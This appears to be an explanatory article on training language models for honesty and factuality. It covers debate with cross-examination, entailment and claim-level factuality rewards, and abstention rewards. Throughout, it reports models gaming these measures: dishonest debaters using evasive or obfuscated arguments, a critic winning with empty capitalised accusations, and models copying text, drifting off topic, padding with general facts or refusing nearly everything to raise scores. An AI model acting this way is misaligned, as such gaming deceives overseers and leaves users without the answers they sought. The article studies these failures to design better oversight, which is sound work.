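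In the example about primes, the opponent asks what "between 5 and 10" means. If the copy answers "more than 5 and at most 10", the claim about two primes is false, because only 7 qualifies. If the copy includes 5 in both ranges, the total is wrong. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show both to the judge. The rules allow the opponent to repeat a question about ten times, so even a debater that gave a different answer only 10% of the time would contradict itself in 65% of such attempts.

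Barnes and colleagues argue that follow-up questions favor honesty. An honest debater can give the same answer in every context, while a dishonest one must either settle the details in advance, which lets the opponent attack the false part, or keep changing them and get caught. The judge is also told to assume that one side is perfectly honest, so a debater who is proven to have lied loses. A consistent false story can pass an ordinary consistency check, but in these debates its fixed details help the opponent find the flaw.

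The advantage isn't automatic. An honest model may accidentally give two answers to a hard question, and a designer has to decide how to count several contradictions that come from the same mistake. Neither debater would challenge a sincere error that they both share. The evidence that cross-examination works in practice consists of several promising examples.

There is also a mathematical argument for cross-examination. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination greatly enlarges the class of problems that a judge with limited time can settle (from PSPACE to NEXP, in the terms of complexity theory). In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters disagree about a very long computation, and the opponent asks for one binary digit of an intermediate result, so the answer has to be 0 or 1. Their rules for human debaters allowed answers of up to 200 characters, which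 is long enough for an evasive answer.

### A debater who commits to nothing

Barnes and colleagues raise this objection, writing that their argument fails if a debater says "nothing that's specific enough" to expose a flaw or an inconsistency. For example, if ten copies of a debater all answer "it depends", comparing their answers reveals no contradiction.

They replied that a debater needs specific claims to make a case. If a copy of the debater won't say whether some claim is true, the debater can't rely on that claim later, because the opponent will quote the refusal. They were hopeful that this would work but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

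The reply works well for their trials, where the dishonest debater had to persuade a judge that a particular wrong answer was right. It is weaker for a model answering a user's question, because the model may only need to defend "it depends". Evasion is then penalized only if the judge prefers a specific answer to a vague one when both survive questioning, so the designer must still decide how much to reward specific answers.

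Suppose a bakery sells 200 loaves a day at $4 each, and the owner asks a model what would happen at $5. The model answers that a higher price may affect demand, depending on the customers. An opponent then asks several copies of the model whether sales could fall and whether they could stay the same, and every copy answers yes to both. Both outcomes are possible, so a consistency check finds no contradiction.

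The opponent then asks for the probability that the bakery will sell fewer than 180 loaves a day at the new price. If the model repeats that sales depend on the customers, it loses the point. If it answers 50%, it has made a forecast that someone can score. Suppose the opponent forecasts 90%, the owner raises the price, and sales fall to 160. The model's 50% then gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the opponent's 90% gets 0.01, where lower is better.

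One result like this could be luck. But if the opponent is a copy of the same model and does better over many questions, the model probably had information that its answers left out, which is the evidence we need to call them strategically vague. Answering 90% just to sound decisive would gain the opponent nothing on average, because the Brier score favors honest estimates.

### Demanding a yes, a no or a number

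Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a strict form of cross-examination in which a debater erases the opponent's memory of the debate and asks it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. If declining to commit also counts as a loss, the opponent can no longer safely answer "it depends".

One reader suggested a similar rule in the comments under the writeup by Barnes and colleagues. The questioner would put a yes-or-no question to both a debater and a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, and would win outright if their answers differed. Another reader pointed out that the two could say "yes" to everything, and proposed reversing the question at random, so that one might hear "Is the animal a dog?" and the other "Is the animal not a dog?" Two yeses would then be a contradiction. Shuffling labels works for the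 same reason in tests of whether a model agrees with its own answers.

The reader who suggested the rule also saw that a questioner could abuse it by asking something so obscure that two honest people would answer differently. Other questions have no correct yes-or-no answer. Barnes and Christiano mention "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false when France has no king. Debaters therefore need a way to reject a question, and the judge has to decide whether the rejection is fair. Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question to address the debater's complaint, and quoting the refusals to the judge if the debater keeps refusing.

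Treating silence as a loss is hardest on an honest debater who doesn't know the answer. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could build what they call obfuscated arguments, long arguments containing a flaw that neither side could locate. Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that isn't prime but whose factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which.

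A rule that forces a choice makes the honest debater guess. If the argument splits in two ten times and only one of the final pieces contains the flaw, a debater who guesses at every split will find it once in 1,024 debates.

Letting debaters answer with probabilities is fairer. The honest debater can give each claim about RSA-2048 a 50% chance of being true. Another rule that Barnes and Christiano added lets the debater also say that the second claim has a 0% chance of being true if the first is true. Together these answers express exactly what the debater knows.

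The scoring must not reward exaggeration, though. Suppose the correct probability is 98%, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. A judge who rewards whichever forecast turns out closer will favor the exaggeration 98% of the time. A strictly proper score removes that advantage.

Demanding numbers puts pressure on a debater who says too little, but a dishonest debater can still win by making too many specific claims to check. Suppose a long argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, but nobody knows which. The honest debater would rate each step 99.9% likely to be right, and the dishonest one would say almost 100%. A judge who examines a single step will hardly ever see a difference. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this.

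### Newer debate methods

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses these long arguments. A prover breaks an argument into smaller claims, and an opposing estimator gives each one a probability. The estimator can therefore admit uncertainty without finding the flaw. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can also win if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change its conclusion. For example, the case for a program with many overlapping tests is stable because it doesn't depend on any single test.

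In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) examine how a developer might use this method to argue that an AI system is safe. They note that a prover could still define a term differently in different claims, as in the example about primes. Cross-examination avoids this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it, and they hope that later methods will combine the two. When an argument isn't stable, the method returns no answer, which they say is safe, but they add that the method won't be very useful if this happens on a large share of questions.

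Buhl and colleagues also propose a check for uninformative answers. Before anyone used a research paper written by the system, a version of the model trained as a checker would debate whether the paper contained untrue claims and whether it was informative about the original question. The debate would be repeated several times, and the paper would have to pass every time. An empty paper might pass on truth but should fail on informativeness. They concede that true but subtly misleading claims might still get through, and the plan depends on research that nobody has completed.

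Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model at Google DeepMind. As Alice, the model solved math problems, and as Bob, it argued that Alice's solution was wrong. A weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Without Bob, Alice increasingly persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers. With Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak as training continued. Accuracy reached 77.3% with training on the correct answers.

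Alice earned a negative reward for a solution without a final answer. A wrong answer that won none of the judge's eight votes earned zero, so guessing always beat abstaining. This penalizes "I don't know" more than ordinary right-or-wrong grading does. The penalty did little harm in this experiment because every problem had an exact answer, but for the same reason the results are weak evidence about vagueness on open questions.

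Bob had no such pressure to be precise. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Bob tried to locate specific mistakes, but also wrote in bold and capital letters and announced catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In early runs without a length limit, Bob won almost every debate with long critiques, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues warn that such limits can also keep Bob from explaining a subtle flaw clearly. Alice could not cross-examine Bob. Letting Alice ask which line of the solution was wrong, and counting a vague reply against Bob, might discourage empty accusations without shortening useful critiques.

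## Rewarding only supported claims in summaries and long answers

Debate relies on an opponent to find the weak claim in an answer. When developers have a source, a program can instead check every claim against it and reward the model for those the source supports. Researchers tried this early on with summaries, where the source is the article being summarized.

### Summaries that follow from the article

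Developers can train a classifier to estimate the probability that an article entails a summary, and use the estimate as a reward. This is stricter than a contradiction penalty, because a statement that the article neither supports nor contradicts receives little reward. But a summary can score well and still contain little information. For example, a report on a retailer's falling profits entails the summary "a company has published its results".

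Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, warn that a reward based only on entailment could lead a model to copy the article or write less informative summaries. They worked with XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose opening sentences serve as summaries of the rest. These sentences often contain details missing from the rest of the article. Earlier research had found that the articles entailed only about 20% of these summaries, so a model trained on them also learns to add unsupported details.

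To keep the model near its starting point, they combined two terms in the reward. The first was the logarithm of the probability of entailment. The second compared how likely each word was under the original model and under the new one, and it lowered the reward when the new model came to favor wording that the original would rarely have used. This second term had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.2 in another. (The two versions also chose their words with different amounts of randomness, so the weight may not explain all of the difference between them.)

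| | Original model | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Fully supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Salient, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Share of words that appear in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |

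The classifier in the first row also supplied the reward, and people were much stricter. Even so, they found about twice as many summaries fully supported after training with the lower weight. Those summaries were 18% shorter, but people more often judged that they contained the important information. One likely reason is that many of the lost words were unsupported details, which readers don't miss. A one-sentence summary also has little else to cut, so this result may not carry over to longer texts.

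To see how the more tightly anchored model made its summaries acceptable, Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict had changed during training, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the offense for which police had arrested two people. In 13, it had replaced a specific description with a broader one, for example changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". In 16, it had changed the main claim. Much of the improvement therefore came from saying less, although the summaries still described the same events.

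The anchor did not work for every model size. With the same settings, the average summary length changed only slightly for a model with 11 billion parameters, but a model with 220 million began to write summaries half as long as the reference ones. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger original model may give uninformative summaries a lower probability, which would make the anchor penalize them more.

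A second reward for completing the task can also counteract the pressure to say less. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) scored each sentence of a model's reasoning 1 if the evidence entailed it, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it contradicted the evidence. The model also received a point for a correct final answer, which it was unlikely to reach by filling its reasoning with neutral sentences. Its responses stayed about as long as those of a model rewarded only for correct final answers.

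### Support gained by copying

The last row of the table suggests that copying may explain some of the improvement, because a summary that takes more of its words from the article is usually better supported. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, worked out how much improvement copying alone would produce. They sorted training examples into quarters by how many of the summary's words came from the article, then trained a separate model on each quarter without doing anything to encourage faithfulness.

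On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from a news article's first sentence, the model trained on the quarter of the data with the least copying took 50% of its words from the source, and people rated it 72% faithful. The model trained on the quarter with the most copying took 87% and was rated 89% faithful.

They then tested two published methods for improving faithfulness, which raised it from 83.3% to 87.2% and 86.3%. The methods also raised the share of words taken from the source, from 76.1% to 79.6% and 78.2%. At those levels of copying, a straight line between the two nearest comparison models gives faithfulness of 87.8% and 87.5%, so the published methods did no better than a model that copied as much.

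But faithfulness didn't require copying. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgments to pick the most original faithful summary from the four models' outputs, faithfulness was 98% and only 64% of the words came from the source. A trained program that chose without those judgments reached 84.2% faithfulness at 65% copying, about two and a half points above the line.

The problem has returned in search assistants, which answer questions from passages they retrieve. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward based on the share of its sentences that the passages supported. Before training, sentences the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied, so copying tended to raise the reward.

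| Training | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Matches with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Support reward, anchored to the original | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Support reward with a penalty for copying | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

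They call a sentence "empty" if it follows from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The plain reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9% while the answers shrank to less than a fifth of their length. Penalizing copying stopped it, but the model then declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. The anchor, which had worked well for Roit and colleagues, limited the damage here, but the model still refused more often and wrote more empty sentences.

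Pham and colleagues give a sentence credit only if the model wrote it instead of copying it, it doesn't follow from the question alone, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with all the other sentences the model sampled for the same question. Ordinary training rewards every sentence in an answer equally, so it also makes empty sentences in good answers more likely.

They tried this in 20 combinations of models and datasets. In the median case, the error rate of the model's own sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported sentences rose by 46%. Two judge models rated the answers about as good as the original model's, and they preferred none of the other trained models to the original. However, the second test checks only whether a sentence adds information to what the question already says, not how much, so "The song came out in the twentieth century" could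 pass.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A question such as "Tell me about Marie Curie" has no source article, so the checker must also find the evidence. Three methods have become standard, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how each was meant to improve on the last. FActScore (2023) has a model split a biography into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and checks each one. SAFE (2024), which covers other subjects, rewrites claims so that they make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name, and discards claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and looks them up on the web. Its developers dropped SAFE's relevance check because it also removed many verifiable claims.

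The usual score is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. An answer scores 100% whether it makes one claim or fifty, as long as every claim is supported. If one of the fifty is unsupported, the long answer drops to 98% and scores lower than the answer with a single supported claim.

F1@*K* also measures how much the answer says. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, capped at 1, and F1@*K* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. With a target of 20, an answer consisting of one supported claim has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05, so it scores 0.095, while an answer consisting of fifty supported claims scores 1.

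Amatya and colleagues trained one model with FAITH, a method built around short questions, and the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3. It had the highest precision of the six models they compared, 37% against 35% for the original model, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer. Its F1@20 was 0.037, a tenth of the original's.

An answer with no claims has a precision of 0/0, so the designer has to decide what it scores. On a set of general instructions, FAITH's precision was 10% when such answers counted as zero and 78% when Amatya and colleagues left them out. The second figure would have put it ahead of every other model, even though it rarely made any claims.

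The target *K* is also rather arbitrary. Evaluators usually set it to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so it depends on which models they include. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could shift F1@*K* by more than 0.1 for identical answers. A model gains nothing from supported claims beyond the target, while any further errors still lower its precision. A single target can also exceed the number of facts anyone has recorded about an obscure person.

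Any true claim counts toward the target, whether or not it matters. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compares an answer with a list of facts drawn from documents about the question, so a model can't make up for a missing key fact with a trivial one. VeriScore has no such list. The claims it counted as supported included bare song titles, the same fact about a person reworded several times, and general remarks about what garden designers do. For the models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions when Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims.

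These scores can also penalize a model for stating little-known facts, because a true claim counts as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The choice of source matters even more. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about twenty points, since the article confirmed only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. A model trained with such a checker would learn to stick to the facts that are easiest to find.

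### Early factuality tuning

The first methods to train on these scores collected their examples in advance. Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each prompt and ranked them by FActScore. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the lower-scoring one without a separate reward model. FLAME (2024) extended this to ordinary instructions, using factual precision to rank answers only when the instruction called for facts. For those instructions, it also trained the model on its own answers instead of human-written ones, because training on facts a model doesn't know can encourage it to make things up.

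Chen and colleagues note that in many of these studies, training for precision made answers shorter and less detailed. One reason is that removing false statements shortens an answer, so the preferred answer in each pair tends to be the shorter one, and the model learns to write short answers. They saw both effects when they tried the older methods. Training a model on its most precise answers raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. For DPO, they avoided that loss by using only pairs of similar length. Precision rose to 67.8% with 25.7 supported claims, but a judge model rated the new answers better than the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

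Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at full size, using substitutes for parts that its developers had not released. Their version beat standard training on biographies by 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. That paper had found no loss of helpfulness, as a judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's 51% of the time. In the new test, the figure was 38%. When the team applied the method to a smaller model, supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 10.6 with no gain in precision.

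FactAlign, also from 2024, used F1@100 to decide which answers were good, so very short answers couldn't qualify. Its published model made 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones than the model it started from. However, Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gain when they retrained a smaller model without some of the original data.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

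Chen and colleagues wanted to score new answers throughout training instead of relying on pairs collected beforehand. This required a much faster checker, and they cut the time VeriScore takes per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, with this reward:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *W* is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above a reference model's, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

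The first two terms work out as follows for four possible answers.

| Answer | Precision term only | With λ = 0.01 | With λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, correct | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 5 claims, all correct | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 50 claims, 40 correct | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 50 claims, all correct | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.37 |

Fifty correct claims score higher than one even without the detail term, because of the extra 1 in the denominator. The two middle rows are the more realistic comparison. Five safe facts score higher than forty correct facts mixed with ten errors, both without the detail term and with a detail weight of 0.01. At a weight of 0.1, the longer answer scores higher.

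We can also ask when one more claim is worth adding. With the precision term alone, a claim that has a probability *p* of being supported raises the expected score if

*p* > *F*/(*T* + 1)

so it has to be safer than the answer's current score. After five correct claims, the sixth must be more than 83% likely to be right. After twenty, the next one must be more than 95% likely. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers these thresholds to about 75% and 86%.

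This helps explain why the number of supported claims rose when Chen and colleagues trained on precision alone. The original model averaged 23.5 supported claims and 22.1 unsupported ones, for a score of about 0.50. At that score, adding a claim that is more likely than not to be supported raises the score, and so does dropping one that is less likely. Training did both, and the averages moved to 30.0 supported and 10.1 unsupported. But the safest claims a model can add are often general statements that don't answer the question.

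They trained five versions of the model and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose a trained version's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
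| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version trained on precision and detail had the highest precision in the table and more supported claims than all but one other version, yet its answers were the least popular. Chen and colleagues found that it had added true but general statements with little bearing on the question. Judged only by counting claims, it would have looked better than the version they adopted, which was trained on precision and relevance. The adopted version's precision was 1.5 points lower than that of the version trained on precision alone, but its win rate was 11 points higher.

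The weight on detail also matters. With a weight of 0.01, the model made 13% more supported claims than the adopted version and still won more than half of its comparisons. With a weight of 0.1, it made 88% more supported claims than the original model, but its win rate fell below 50%, so the relevance term no longer compensated.

### Why a model drifts when it knows little

Chen and colleagues added the relevance term after seeing answers like the one about Leon Wildes, which moved from the man to immigration law. Amatya and colleagues found similar answers when they trained a model with the same precision term but no relevance term. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it didn't know him, described what garden designers do and listed some famous ones. It described the Shaolin Temple when asked about a humorist called Shaolin, and explained the origin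 of the name Alexandre when asked about Alexandre Hohagen.

The answer about Diego Suarez scored 0.93 on the precision term, close to the maximum. If the model had stopped after saying it didn't know him, it would have made no claims about the world and scored 0. The relevance term could have added at most 0.1, and only if the judge preferred that admission to the reference answer. A designer would have to raise μ above 0.93 before "I don't know" could outscore the drifting answer.

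If the reward encourages drift, it should do so most on questions the model knows little about. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the hardest set, the original model gave only 7.8 supported claims per answer. The version trained on precision and relevance gave 20.2, the largest increase on any set, but this was also the only set where its win rate was below half, at 47.1%. Training didn't supply new facts about these subjects, so the extra claims were either facts the model had previously left out or facts about something else, and the published averages don't show how many were of each kind.

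Amatya and colleagues' attempt to repeat the experiment provides limited evidence because they ran only about a tenth of the original training and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general instructions, and the number of supported claims fell slightly on both. They found irrelevant claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies and showed that the reward was higher for biographies with more of them. But the share was at least as large for the other methods that produced long answers, so training with this reward had not visibly made irrelevant claims more common. Adding the relevance term and training again barely changed the results.

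### Checking answers against a list of facts

A reward that counts claims gives credit for any fact, so a designer might instead list the facts a good answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built such lists from the model's own knowledge. The original model answered each question eight times. The researchers then split the answers into claims, checked the claims against Wikipedia, removed duplicates and unimportant items, and kept the supported claims as a checklist.

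The reward had three main parts. Recall was the share of the checklist that the answer covered correctly. Checklist precision was the share of the covered items that it got right. The truthfulness score was the average estimated probability that each claim in the answer was true, whether or not the claim was on the checklist. A small model trained on the checked claims made these estimates. Smaller terms rewarded overall quality and discouraged excessive length.

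They trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights on the three parts. The first two result columns are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and the win rates are for LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers.

| Weights on recall, checklist precision and truthfulness | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.66 | 0.44 | |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0% |
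| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8% |

With truthfulness alone, the model became much more precise but lost nearly half of its recall. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a factuality reward making long answers less informative, even though an answer with no claims scored zero. Giving half of the weight to the checklist kept recall at its original level while precision still rose by 12 points. The very high win rates are partly due to a weak opponent, since the original model had not yet learned to follow instructions. But the method also won 97.6% of LongFact comparisons when Li, Wang and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to do so. The win rates may also reflect a judge's bias toward long answers.

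The same experiments also tested a simpler remedy on a related model. Training on FActScore alone raised precision on LongWiki from 0.53 to 0.65, but lowered recall from 0.50 to 0.47 and won only 29.6% of LongFact comparisons. When the researchers also rewarded the number of claims, recall rose to 0.62 and the win rate to 70.3%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, rewarding detail without relevance had made the answers less popular. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the two studies used different models, judges and questions. Still, rewarding detail evidently doesn't always lead to drift.

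A checklist penalizes omissions and gives no recall credit for drifting off topic. It also limits the model to what it could already say and Wikipedia could confirm. Rewarding coverage too heavily can cause the opposite problem, as *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes for rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. Models learned to exploit rewards that only counted how many criteria an answer met. The proposed fix adds a precision term that requires each part of the answer to be both correct and necessary.

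### All-or-nothing rewards and marked reasoning

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a binary reward. An answer scores 1 if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also scores 1. Because adding a claim can lower the score but never raise it, this rule should favor short answers more strongly than any other.

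In long answers from Qwen3-8B, the share of incorrect claims fell by 39%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The score on AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, dropped by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a reward based on VeriScore.

The safeguards around the reward probably explain much of this. A penalty kept the model near its starting point, and the researchers stopped training if the score on any of their tests of general ability fell by more than 10%. The reward penalized only contradictions, so the model lost no reward for true but obscure claims that the documents didn't mention. If every sampled answer to a difficult prompt contains an error, they all score 0, so that prompt doesn't train the model to write shorter answers. Longer training with weaker safeguards could have produced a model that said very little.

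*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on five sets of questions and found almost no difference in VeriScore's F1. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the all-or-nothing reward. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. F1 doesn't measure how well an answer serves the user, so this doesn't contradict the AlpacaEval result. A baseline that trained the models to abstain scored only 30.2 for Qwen and 24.2 for Llama, because a refusal contains no supported claims.

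Luo and colleagues' own method separates what a model considers from what it tells the user. They checked each step of the model's reasoning and labeled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answers, dropping or softening claims from unreliable steps. Training on these examples taught the model to label its own steps and answer accordingly. Average F1 rose to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B and 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The model could still explore doubtful ideas in its reasoning, so it didn't have to avoid a subject to keep errors out of its answer. The result depends on how well the model labels its steps, since a true fact from a step marked unreliable also disappears.

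### The same five answers under different rewards

Suppose a user asks about a little-known chemist, and a model can make 20 specific claims about her, 14 of them correct. The model could give all 20, give only the five safest, or make every claim broad enough to be true. It could also give 20 correct facts about chemistry, or say it doesn't know. The table shows how these answers would score if the checkers made no mistakes. The checklist column uses the weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 and assumes a list with the correct version of all 20 claims.

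| Answer | *F*/(*T* + 1) | With 0.1 log(1 + *F*) added | F1@20 | Checklist reward | No contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, 14 correct | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| The five safest claims | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 20 broad claims | 0.95 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 1 |
| 20 facts about chemistry | 0.95 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

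Only F1@20 ranks the full answer above the five safest claims. The full answer's six errors outweigh its extra detail even with the larger detail weight, and also under the checklist, which puts half its weight on truthfulness. If the model dropped only the six wrong claims, the checklist reward would be 0.93, well above the score for the five safest claims. How much a model omits under this reward therefore depends on how well it can identify its own errors.

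An answer that drifts to facts about chemistry scores as well as any other in three of the first four columns, and it scores below the full answer only on the checklist. A relevance judge could help, but at Chen and colleagues' weight of 0.1, the full answer would reach 0.77 and still score below the drifting one. The weight would have to be above 0.29 for the full answer to score higher. Abstaining earns nothing in the first four columns, which prevents a model from refusing everything but also gives a model that knows nothing about the chemist a reason to say something else.

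The broad claims score highest, or tie for highest, in every column except possibly the checklist one, where the result depends on whether the checker accepts "born in the nineteenth century" as a match for "born in 1867". The other rewards count each phrase as one supported claim, so giving the exact year doesn't raise the score.

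## Teaching a model to abstain without teaching it to refuse everything

With a penalty of λ for wrong answers, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). But training works by repeatedly making responses that scored well a little more likely, and the model may learn a different rule. Some researchers using this kind of scoring have produced models that abstain sensibly, while others have produced models that refuse nearly everything.

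### Training with three rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checker scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
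4. Answers with a positive result become more likely, and answers with a negative result become less likely.

Suppose a model tries a question eight times, scoring 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If it gets two right and three wrong and abstains three times, its average score is −0.125, so abstaining is slightly better than average and becomes a little more likely. If it gets three right and two wrong, the average is 0.125 and abstaining becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain where its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, which is the 50% threshold that a penalty of 1 implies. Right-or-wrong scoring does not encourage abstaining in this way.

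Wei and colleagues trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from a test called CRAG, giving it up to 50 web pages to consult per question.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three rewards, −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| Three rewards, 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
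| Three rewards, 0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

When abstaining scored 0, the error rate fell by more than half and the share of correct answers rose. Compared with training that scored answers only as right or wrong, this method lowered the share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points and the error rate by 20. The model abstained on 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly.

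Without web pages, abstention reduced correct answers more. Another open model, Qwen2.5-7B, cut its errors on CRAG from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, it abstained 91% of the time and its correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

The checker mattered as much as the rewards. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to judge the answers. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model got 3.6% of the questions wrong and essentially none right, and abstained on the rest. This is probably because a strict checker rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

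### Models that stopped answering

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried the same three rewards on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google. With 64 questions per training step, the model soon abstained on everything, a failure they call the "abstention trap".

They traced it to the mix of answers early in training. Among the groups that could teach the model anything about abstaining, most contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining scores above average, however small its advantage over a wrong answer. Groups with a correct answer could discourage abstaining, but there were fewer of them. Once every sample for a question is an abstention, the scores are all equal, so step 3 gives zero for each and the model learns nothing more from that question.

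The size of the reward for abstaining can determine whether a model learns to refuse everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Qwen 4B: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
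|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.8% | 6.6% | 48.6% | 65.4% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 0% | 50.8% | 60.6% | 0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 7% | 46.4% | 60.0% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 15% | 78% | 6% | 55.7% | 16% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 48.0% | 41% | 10.3% |

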